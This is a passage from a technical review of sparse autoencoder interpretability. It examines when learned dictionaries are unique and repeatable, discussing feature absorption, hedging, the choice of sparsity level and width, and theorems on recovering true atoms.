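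Atom similarity in the table is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two seeds. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. Code difference is measured relative to the length of the codes. The last column shows results with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) in place of both encoders.

| SAE | Squared error | R | Atom similarity | Support overlap | Code difference | Support overlap with OMP |
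|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | | | |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 |
| **DINOv2** | | | | | | |
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.320 |
| AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.374 |
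| iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.386 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.305 |

The TopK dictionaries for Pythia had a similarity of 0.813, but their supports overlapped by only 0.398, which means the two SAEs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents.

Part of the explanation is that vectors with a cosine of 0.813 are less similar than they sound. Two unit vectors with that cosine are 36° apart, and their difference has a length of 0.61.

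Weak latents probably account for much of the rest. If all 40 weights were equal, sharing 23 latents would make the codes differ by about 93% of their length. The measured difference was 49%, so the unmatched latents must have had smaller weights than the matched ones. A TopK SAE selects 40 latents for every activation, and when several candidates for the last places are nearly tied, small differences between the dictionaries determine which ones it selects.

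Nelson and colleagues attribute the mismatch to poor conditioning, and the results with the penalty provide some evidence for this. On Pythia, the penalty lowered R from 0.183 to 0.114 and raised the overlap with OMP from 0.398 to 0.472, although the atoms became slightly less similar. With the SAE's own encoder, the overlap fell on Pythia and rose on DINOv2.

They describe OMP as an "oracle", but on real activations its results were less consistent than those of the SAE's own encoder in all eight cases. OMP is a greedy method, and it isn't guaranteed to find the right code with any of these dictionaries. The encoder's results may be more consistent without being more accurate.

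The more stable SAEs weren't clearly more useful. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests, the four versions on Pythia detected known concepts almost equally well, with scores from 0.906 to 0.909. TopK was best at removing unwanted correlations from a classifier (0.381, against 0.293 to 0.348 for the others), and iSAE-ME damaged the language model's predictions the least.

### Opposed atoms

Zhu and colleagues, cited by Nelson and colleagues, found that trained SAEs often contain pairs of atoms pointing in opposite directions. When latents are nonnegative, representing a variable that takes both signs requires such a pair.

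An opposed pair of atoms, such as "warm" and "cold", has an absolute cosine close to 1, which makes the coherence condition useless. The pair also breaks approximate RIP, because if one activation uses "warm" and another uses "cold", their combined support contains both atoms, and δ is close to 1.

This ambiguity rarely matters when weights are nonnegative. An activation coded as "warm" at 1 could also be coded as "warm" at 2 and "cold" at 1, but the second code uses an extra latent, so an SAE is unlikely to use it. The theory for signed weights still rules out these dictionaries because of the ambiguity.

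AbsTopK lets one atom represent both directions. On synthetic data with random atoms, it raised atom similarity from 0.606 to 0.935. But half of the true weights there were negative, so TopK would have needed 8,192 latents and had only 4,096. On Pythia, AbsTopK raised support overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, the largest gain from any single change on the two real models, though it also slightly increased reconstruction error.

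R may be higher on Pythia than for random atoms because related features have overlapping directions. Three or four opposed pairs would also be enough to explain the difference, since each pair among the 80 atoms adds 0.025 to R. But they probably aren't the cause, because AbsTopK doesn't need such pairs and its R was also 0.183.

### Why the better encoder helped only on synthetic data

The five-step encoder of iSAE-ME nearly solved both synthetic problems, the first with random true atoms and the second with clustered ones.

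| SAE | Squared error | R | Atom similarity | Support overlap | Support overlap with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random atoms** | | | | | |
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| **Clustered atoms** | | | | | |
| TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
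| AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

With random atoms, OMP already got consistent codes from the AbsTopK dictionaries, so the one-pass encoder was the main problem, and replacing it helped. On Pythia and DINOv2, replacing the encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions but made both the atoms and the codes less repeatable.

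Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is mainly optimisation, because the lower error shows that the encoder is expressive enough. Another explanation fits the results equally well. The synthetic data have an exact sparse solution, and reducing the error to almost zero forces every SAE towards it. On Pythia the error remains at about 15%, and many different dictionaries may reach that level. If so, a more flexible encoder would have more ways to reach it. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs of this size may be too small to represent real activations well.

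The clustered test also shows that a well-conditioned dictionary isn't necessarily correct. The penalty lowered R to 0.095, but iSAE-ME, which had the same penalty and by far the best results, ended at 0.230. The true atoms were close together, so an accurate dictionary probably had to be poorly conditioned.

More accurate codes don't always make real dictionaries less repeatable. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) removed the encoder and computed every code with FISTA during training. They then refitted the active weights without the L1 penalty to undo its shrinkage. They also penalised atoms that were active together and too similar. The table shows what each step contributed with 12,288 atoms and roughly 110 to 130 active latents.

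| Version | Atom similarity | Code correlation | Near-duplicate atoms | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| FISTA only | 0.29 | 0.17 | 2,144 | 9,767 |
| With refitting | 0.84 | 0.73 | 3,191 | 0 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.30 | 0.16 | 239 | 8,652 |
| With both | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| **CLIP** | | | | |
| FISTA only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 | 0 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 | 0 |
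| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 | 0 |
| With both | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 |

On Pythia, solving for each code did not help until refitting corrected the shrinkage. This supports the view that training details matter as much as the encoder's power.

The versions without the similarity penalty also show that a dictionary can be repeatable but poorly conditioned. On CLIP, FISTA alone gave an atom similarity of 0.84, although three quarters of the atoms were near-duplicates. With duplicates, even a code with one active latent is nearly ambiguous. Choi and colleagues found that the refitted version's similarity scores fell once they removed its duplicates, while the full method's scores stayed high.

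### Building the condition into the dictionary

A penalty encourages good conditioning but doesn't guarantee it. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, tries to guarantee unique codes through the design of the dictionary. Each atom may have only c nonzero coordinates, at positions chosen at random before training. If the atoms in each small group mostly use different coordinates, they can't cancel one another.

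Suppose that any group of up to 2k atoms touches at least a fraction 1 − γ of the coordinates it would touch if no two atoms shared any. Let β be the largest coordinate of any atom in absolute value, relative to the size it would have if all c were equally large. Mendoza-Smith proves that the spark is greater than 2k if

2β²γ < 1.

The proof assigns each coordinate to the atom with the largest weight among those that use it. The condition ensures that the other atoms' contributions are too small to bring the total to zero.

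Since β is at least 1, γ has to be below ½, which is hard to achieve at realistic sizes. The main experiments use d = 512 and k = 64. With c = 50, 128 atoms have 6,400 nonzero entries spread over only 512 coordinates, so γ is at least 0.92 and the condition can't hold. With c = 7, γ is at least 0.43, and the condition could hold only if no coordinate were more than 8% above its equal share. Mendoza-Smith measured both quantities on trained SAEs and reports that none of the SAEs met the condition. For d = 768 and k = 40, the condition would require c to be at most 19.

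The restriction also reduces accuracy. On Pythia-70M, the SAE with c = 7 had a relative reconstruction error of 0.54, compared with 0.34 for an ordinary SAE. It preserved 82% of the activation's contribution to the model's predictions, compared with 95%.

Meeting the condition would guarantee only that a dictionary's codes are unique. The dictionary could still be wrong, and the design makes this likely in layers where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, because nothing then pushes the network to confine a feature to a few coordinates.

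## Whether real activations are sparse and varied enough

The uniqueness theorems also require the data to have enough samples, varied combinations of features, and few features active at once. When the data violate one of these conditions, several dictionaries may fit equally well, or there may still be a single best dictionary whose atoms are not the network's features. The SAE for Pythia-160M from the last section can serve as a test case. It has m = 4,096 atoms and k = 40 active latents, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* trained it on 512 million tokens.

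### The number of samples

There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports of 40 atoms out of 4,096. Hillar and Sommer's theorem for random weights requires 41 samples on each, or about 10⁹⁸ in total. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires only 4,096 supports, but more than 10⁹⁸ samples on each. The table shows how often a given set of atoms would occur in 512 million tokens if supports were random and all atoms equally common.

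| Atoms active together | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|
| One given atom | 5,000,000 |
| A given pair | 48,000 |
| A given three | 440 |
| A given four | 4 |
| A given five | 0.04 |
| A given support of 40 | 10⁻⁸⁸ |

So we can't apply the combinatorial theorems to an SAE of this size. Garfinkle and Hillar note that one could in principle certify a learned dictionary by checking that it and its codes meet their conditions, but that check would fail here because there are too few samples.

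The data may still determine the dictionary, because nobody has shown that uniqueness requires so many samples. The dictionary has about 3.1 million unknown entries. Each activation supplies 768 equations and introduces only 40 unknown weights, so equations outnumber unknowns after about 4,300 activations. This rough count ignores the choice of supports and isn't a proof, but it suggests that 512 million tokens could be plenty.

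The polynomial-time algorithms lead to the same conclusion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the correlation method of Arora, Ge and Moitra needs about 6.6 million samples at this size. But its other conditions rule it out, since it allows at most about 28 active features even before constants and requires them to be nearly independent.

More data makes SAEs more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already near its final level at 25 million. Two full-size runs with different seeds also disagree, so these shares shouldn't be judged against 100%. They also prove that training on a fixed fraction of the data gives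 the same features in the limit of unlimited data. But they assume that all minimisers of the loss have the same features, so more data can't establish uniqueness when minimisers have different features.

### A feature that never occurs alone

Suppose that feature p is active whenever feature c is, as "starts with S" is whenever the token is "short". As with "cat" and "animal" earlier, every support that contains c then contains p, so the singleton intersection property fails. If the weights are u on p and w on c, then for any number t

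up + wc = (u − tw)p + w(c + tp).

The atom c + tp can therefore replace c without adding a nonzero weight anywhere.

Whether the sparsest dictionary is unique depends on the weights u and w. If the ratio u/w varies continuously, no value of t removes p from more than a negligible share of the samples, so all these dictionaries are equally sparse and the data do not determine t. If u and w are always equal, setting t = 1 removes p from every sample that contains c. Minimizing the number of nonzero weights then picks out one dictionary, but it contains the atom p + c instead of the true atom c.

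Even when the weights vary, an L1 penalty favours tilting the child's atom towards the parent's, as with "dog" and "labrador". This raises t until the weight on p would turn negative.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and produced it in a small experiment. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the atom for feature 1 became the sum of the two, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was active. The other two latents stayed correct. A one-pass encoder can easily produce absorption. If p and c are unit vectors for features 0 and 1, encoder weights of p − c for feature 0's latent and c for feature 1's latent give 0 and 1 on the activation p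 + c.

The nesting doesn't have to be perfect. In another run, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, which is enough to satisfy the singleton intersection property, but the latent for feature 0 still fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both were active. Measuring sparsity by the number of nonzero weights creates a similar bias if the two features have equal weights and the code may use negative ones. Replacing the atom c with p + c removes one weight each time the features occur together and adds one each time c occurs alone, so it shortens the average code if p accompanies c more than half the time.

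Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a variable whose value they knew, the first letter of a token. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a latent that seems to track "starts with S" but does not fire on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a supervised probe uses to detect S, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly.

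Zeroing this latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. With the probe's direction removed from the atom, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" atom contains the "starts with S" direction and that the model uses it.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the letter's main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent dominates. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a score that also counts partial absorption and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

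More data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less absorption than the one trained on 500 million. Choosing activations far apart from one another, to make the training data more varied, also gave no consistent improvement. The theory predicts this, because the word "short" always starts with S, whichever real text is selected.

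Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when one parent atom is cheaper than several child atoms. They call this absorption too, although here the parent replaces the children. Each child is v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared direction and the directions rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to one another. Let λ be the cost of one active latent. With n active children, coding each child costs λn, while coding only the parent costs λ plus a squared error of α²n. The parent alone is cheaper when

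λ > α²n/(n − 1).

An exact code with separate atoms for v and each rᵢ needs n + 1 latents, which is always more than a code using the child atoms needs, because those atoms already contain v.

One study of SAEs for Pythia-160M measured how much better the atoms matched a word family's shared direction than its members' own directions. On families not used to develop the measure, the ordering roughly fitted the prediction, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. The researchers designed this measure after finding that family size dominated their preregistered one. Steering the model with parent and child directions had equal effects, so the evidence is more about the space a family occupies than about any single atom.

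A different loss can favour separate atoms. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary so that each part reconstructs the activation without the rest. The smallest part has room only for general features, so a parent's latent has to fire for all its children. In a toy experiment in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary SAE absorbed the parents, while a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same data recovered the true features, so the difference came from the loss.

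*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a harder test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, about two thirds of them arranged in trees. The Matryoshka SAE did best of the SAEs, but its latents identified their features with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of only about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Hierarchy is only part of the reason, because the SAEs also had too few latents (4,096) to represent each feature separately.

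SAEs can split a visual concept across several atoms for a related reason. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that an SAE's loss is a sum over separate image patches, so shuffling the patches leaves it unchanged. The loss does not favour one atom that covers a whole object over several that each cover a part. In real vision models, however, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than random patches from the same image do.

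Their alternative splits each code into a smooth part, which neighbouring patches tend to share, and a local part. It improved recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2, its latents matched concepts better, but its reconstruction was worse.

The dependence here is between patches, not between features in one activation, so it differs from the parent-child problem. It doesn't remove uniqueness, because the combinatorial theorems don't assume independent samples. It is extra information that an ordinary SAE ignores, and it could help choose between dictionaries that fit about equally well.

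### Features that are rarely off

Many SAEs have latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, which is hard to reconcile with sparsity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates these dense latents. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents instead and trained another SAE. The first new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the control, so the dense signals are present in the activations.

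Dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Such a pair probably represents a single variable that can be positive or negative and is nonzero on most tokens. Some dense latents track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting the next token.

If a variable is always on, every other feature occurs only with it. *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that co-occurrence alone doesn't make one feature the parent of another, because by that standard very frequent latents become the parents of many unrelated ones. That is a fair objection to treating such pairs as related in meaning, but only their co-occurrence matters for uniqueness.

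Suppose r variables are always on, with varied values of either sign. Uniqueness then fails in part, because adding any combination of their atoms to any other atom, or mixing the r atoms among themselves, doesn't change the number of active features. The data can still determine the r-dimensional subspace these atoms span. Once that subspace is projected out, the data can also determine the other atoms, if what remains meets the theorems' conditions. Features that are on for 10% or 20% of tokens do less harm, because other features also occur without them. But they still count toward the k active features, and they break the assumption of roughly equal frequencies behind several algorithms.

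A direction may lack a fixed meaning even if the data determine it. Sun and colleagues steered text generation with pairs of dense latents from the middle layers and asked a language model which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the answer was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

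### Features with more than one dimension

Some variables can't be represented along a single direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites work by Engels and colleagues that found circular representations of some concepts in language models. Suppose a variable is an angle θ that adds (cos θ, sin θ) to the activation in some plane. An exact code with weights of either sign needs two atoms, but any two non-parallel directions in the plane will work, so the data determine the plane but not which atoms span it.

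The result changes if only one latent may represent the angle. With n atoms spaced evenly around the circle, the error is at most sin(π/n), which is 0.38 for eight atoms and 0.03 for a hundred. If all angles are equally common, rotating the whole ring doesn't change the average error, so the dictionary is still not unique. But if only seven angles occur, as they might for the days of the week, seven atoms give an exact code with one active latent per angle. That dictionary is unique if no smaller code is possible, but it has seven separate atoms where the network has one circular variable.

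*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs more generally as covering a curved surface with flat patches. Its theorem gives conditions under which two training runs find the same patches. Even then, the patches could be a convenient way to approximate the surface rather than variables the network uses.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

The SAE for Pythia-160M leaves about 17% of the squared length of its activations unexplained. Some of this error may be nonlinear, according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, another paper by Engels and colleagues, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite. Enough data would average out independent random noise, but it doesn't remove nonlinear error.

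Suppose the network adds an extra vector g whenever two on/off features are both active. The activations are then the same as if a third feature existed that occurred only with the other two, which is the parent-child problem with two parents. If the SAE has no latent for g, the two atoms absorb part of it. When the two features occur together as often as each occurs alone, least squares with the correct codes has a unique solution, in which each atom differs from the true feature vector by a third of g.

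The error could also have a form that no reasonably small set of directions can describe. The model y = Ax would then have no true dictionary to recover. A single best approximation might still exist, but it would depend on the width and loss the researcher chose.

### The wrong number of active latents

Choosing k too low changes which dictionary is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE limited to one latent per input. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur together in another 40%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. With the true atoms a₁ and a₂, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. With the atoms a₁ and a₁ + a₂, it reconstructs every input exactly. This is absorption again, caused here by the limit on k rather than by a penalty.

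They prove that, with two features and one allowed latent, the true atoms don't minimise the error if the features ever occur together. They also tested milder shortages of latents with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input. With five features, two active on average, they started the SAE at the true atoms and set k to 1.8. Training moved the atoms away from the true ones. Atoms of positively correlated features gained a positive component of each other's direction, and atoms of negatively correlated features gained a negative component. Uncorrelated features did not mix, so a slight shortage is less harmful than one might expect from the one-latent theorem.

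In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, setting k to 11 recovered the true atoms. At k = 5, every latent was a mixture, and the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. A researcher who compared reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar conflict in their later benchmark, where matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the known features poorly.

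Choosing k too high causes a different problem, because spare latents make room for mixtures. One can replace a₁ by a₁ − a₂ and write

x₁a₁ = x₁(a₁ − a₂) + x₁a₂,

which needs at most one more active latent. If the limit allows that extra latent, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly and a TopK loss can't distinguish them. In the experiment, k = 18 still gave many correct latents, but others were mixtures. Lowering k to the right value during training recovered the true atoms, whereas raising it from too low a value left many of them wrong. Starting high therefore seems safer.

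For a real model, nobody knows the right k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine between atoms as a guide, since it was lowest near the true k in their synthetic tests. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100, so their k may well be too low. The evidence is indirect, and for one layer of Gemma the average barely changed over a wide range above 200.

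There may also be no single right value of k. At k = 750 on Gemma, the distribution of the atoms' inner products with activations suggested that some latents fired too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, lost less accuracy at high k than BatchTopK SAEs.

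## What is recovered when the dictionary has the wrong size

Nobody knows the true number of features, m, or the right k, so a researcher has to choose the width m′ of an SAE. SAEs of different widths learn different latents from the same activations. There may be no single right dictionary, or there may be one and each SAE has found a different part of it.

### Feature splitting

When Bricken and colleagues widened their SAE, separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII replaced the single latent for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters). They called this feature splitting. If features kept splitting indefinitely, the researcher's choice of width would determine how fine-grained they are.

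In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, and used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method, stitching, copies a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent is novel, because it adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched version includes it twice. To avoid testing every combination, they sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any atom in the smaller SAE. They called a latent novel if that similarity was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or below 0.4 for Gemma.

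An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel relative to an SAE with 768. Adding these novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure", and the closest atoms in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The other 879 latents outnumber the smaller SAE's 768, so some latents in the smaller SAE must have more than one counterpart in the larger one.

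Leask and colleagues' second method trains a meta-SAE, which learns sparse codes for the atoms of another SAE. They trained it on 49,152 atoms with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active per atom. The atom of an "Albert Einstein" latent decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model shown descriptions of one atom's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents' atoms also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so the researchers concluded that large SAEs often learn combinations of simpler units.

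Sparsity can favour atoms that represent combinations of features. If every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, six atoms for the individual colours and shapes describe each input with two active latents, while nine atoms for combinations such as "blue square" need only one.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the atoms' variance. If an "Einstein" atom were an equal mixture of a shared direction and a perpendicular direction specific to Einstein, the shared part would explain 50% of its variance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that atoms share parts than that they have no parts of their own.

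### Too few latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when features are correlated, minimising reconstruction error does not give the ideal result for a narrow SAE, which would be to learn the true atoms of some features and ignore the rest.

Suppose feature 1 is active in 25% of inputs, and feature 2 is active only in a fifth of those. Both have strength 1, and their atoms, a₁ and a₂, are perpendicular. An SAE with a single latent has a mean squared error of 0.05 if its atom is a₁. The best direction is a₁ + 0.24a₂, which lowers the error to 0.038. In an experiment with these frequencies, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent this, because adding some of a₂ doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs.

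In hedging, features that tend to exclude each other mix with a negative sign, while independent features leave the latent correct but shift the SAE's constant offset. As an SAE gets narrower, hedging gets worse and absorption lessens.

Hedging was measured in real models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If the old atoms had contained parts of missing features, they should move along the new atoms as those features get their own latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the old atoms moved much more at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but even at 65,536 they moved more than the random baseline.

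### Too many latents

Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee for oversized dictionaries weakens with every extra atom, but extra atoms can make the search easier. In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) generated 300 samples from 70 atoms in 50 dimensions, with three active at a time, and learned dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms. Adding atoms at first brought the closest learned atoms nearer to the true ones. A dictionary of 70 atoms could have fitted the data perfectly, but the search for one can get stuck in a local minimum. For much larger dictionaries, 300 samples were too few. Sulam and colleagues' distance measure ignores surplus atoms, so a dictionary can score well and still contain hundreds of false atoms. They also prove that a further step can extract the true atoms when coherence is low.

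Those samples contained no noise. Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hiding Data Helps* that when samples are noisy, minimising the standard loss over an oversized dictionary can fail to recover the true atoms, however strong the signal, because the spare atoms can fit the noise. They instead hide part of each sample and score the dictionary on how well it predicts the hidden part.

An L1 penalty causes a different problem, because the optimum of a wide enough dictionary has a separate atom for every direction in the data. Dorrell shows that the optimization becomes convex once the width reaches N(N + 1)/2 for N activations, which is 500,500 for a thousand activations. At that width every local minimum is a global one, so the extra atoms come from the objective and better training wouldn't remove them.

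At practical widths, the number of features can still level off as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports tests on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task that limits how many meaningful features they can have. As the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents, the feature count leveled off when the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1, but kept growing when it was 0.01. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features entirely. A plateau is therefore informative only if the L1 penalty is reasonable, and it doesn't show that the features are the right ones.

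### Why a smaller exact dictionary needs longer codes

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single true dictionary is compatible with SAEs that change with width. Their postulate is that every activation equals Ax exactly, where the m atoms have length 1 and the codes are nonnegative and k-sparse. The dictionary must also satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every 2k-sparse v and some fixed γ above zero. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it makes the codes unique.

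The codes must also be "rich", meaning that for every set of k atoms, the codes on that set do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. This excludes shortcuts like the "blue square" atom, which works only if the strengths of "blue" and "square" keep a fixed ratio. If the strengths vary freely, their combinations fill part of a plane, which no finite number of single atoms can cover. No finite set of texts is rich when k is 2 or more, so richness is an assumption about all possible inputs.

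Now suppose another dictionary B, with m′ atoms and k′-sparse codes, meets the same length condition and reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that:

- k′ can't be smaller than k
- if m′ = m and k′ = k, then B is A with its atoms reordered
- if m′ is smaller than m, then k′ is at least 2k.

Unlike Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this one restricts the rival dictionary too.

The doubling is easy to see if B is just A with one atom removed. Every linearly dependent set in A has at least 2k + 1 atoms, so replacing the missing atom takes at least 2k others. The theorem also covers rivals made of entirely new atoms. For example, let b₁ to b₆ be perpendicular, and let the seven true atoms point along

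b₁ + b₂, b₂ + b₃, b₃ + b₄, b₄ + b₅, b₅ + b₆, b₆ + b₁ and b₁ + b₃.

Any five of these vectors are linearly independent, so k can be 2. The six vectors b₁ to b₆ can also reproduce every input, but an input that combines b₁ + b₂ and b₃ + b₄ needs four of them instead of two.

To prove the general result, Peng and colleagues connect each true atom to the rival atoms used to express it in B. Any n true atoms, for n up to 2k, are linearly independent, so they connect to at least n rival atoms. Any k true atoms connect to at most k′ rival atoms, because richness implies that one set of k′ rival atoms spans them all.

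Suppose k′ is below 2k, and some group of true atoms connects to fewer rival atoms than it has members. The smallest such group has more than 2k members, which can be linked into a tree where each link is a different rival atom that both ends use. Some connected piece of this tree has 2k + 1 atoms and 2k links, and its atoms can be coloured black and white so that every link joins the two colours. The less common colour has at most k atoms, but these connect to all 2k rival atoms in the links, which contradicts the limit of k′.

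No such group can exist, so by Hall's marriage theorem each true atom can be matched with a different rival atom, and m′ is at least m. In the example, the first five atoms form a chain linked by b₂, b₃, b₄ and b₅. The second and fourth atoms in the chain together use four rival atoms, so k′ can't be 3.

For almost every dictionary, the number of active atoms needed after removing atoms is much higher. If m′ is above d, then k′ must be at least 1 + (d − 1)(m − m′)/m. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer atoms would need at least 309 active atoms for some inputs.

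### Common features first

Real SAEs reconstruct their inputs only approximately and probably have far fewer latents than there are features. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, which covers undersized dictionaries whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It assumes that every input has exactly k active features with continuously varying strengths, that the SAE uses the same k, and that no feature always accompanies another.

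Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T be the sum of these shares over all features except the m′ most common. The SAE recovers feature i, in both its direction and when it fires, if

pᵢ ≥ CT,

where C doesn't depend on m or m′. Wider SAEs have a smaller T, so they recover more features, and the common ones come first.

The proof has to show that some set of k learned atoms spans nearly the same space as a set of k true atoms. Hillar and Sommer used a pigeonhole argument for this, which required more samples as the number of possible supports grew. Here the length condition on the learned dictionary prevents nearby activations from having very different codes, so there is a small region where all the codes use the same atoms. Intersecting the spans then isolates individual atoms, as before.

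The guarantee is weak, even ignoring constants. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², it covers on the order of √m′ features, or 64 for an SAE with 4,096 latents. For k = 32, the proof's formulas make C larger than 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sizes. In simulations with 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions, SAEs recovered many more features than the √m′ estimate.

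Another theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which the parent is always active with exactly one child. If a family is common enough, an SAE has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, which fires when that feature is active. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the children's directions are recovered, because subtracting a multiple of the parent's atom from a child's atom leaves the supports unchanged.

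This predicts that a parent feature's latent can disappear and then return as an SAE gets wider. Suppose half of all texts are about a cat and half are about a dog, and the network represents each text as the sum of a "pet" atom and either a "cat" or a "dog" atom. The three atoms are perpendicular, and each has strength 1 when it is present.

| Latents for the family | Atoms, before rescaling | Squared error | Does one latent fire for every pet? |
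|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 0 | No |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 0 | Yes |

With fixed strengths, the third row is no more accurate than the second. The separate atoms have an advantage only if the strengths vary and the SAE is allowed to use two latents for the family. Peng and colleagues call mixtures like "pet + cat" molecules.

### Tests on embedding models

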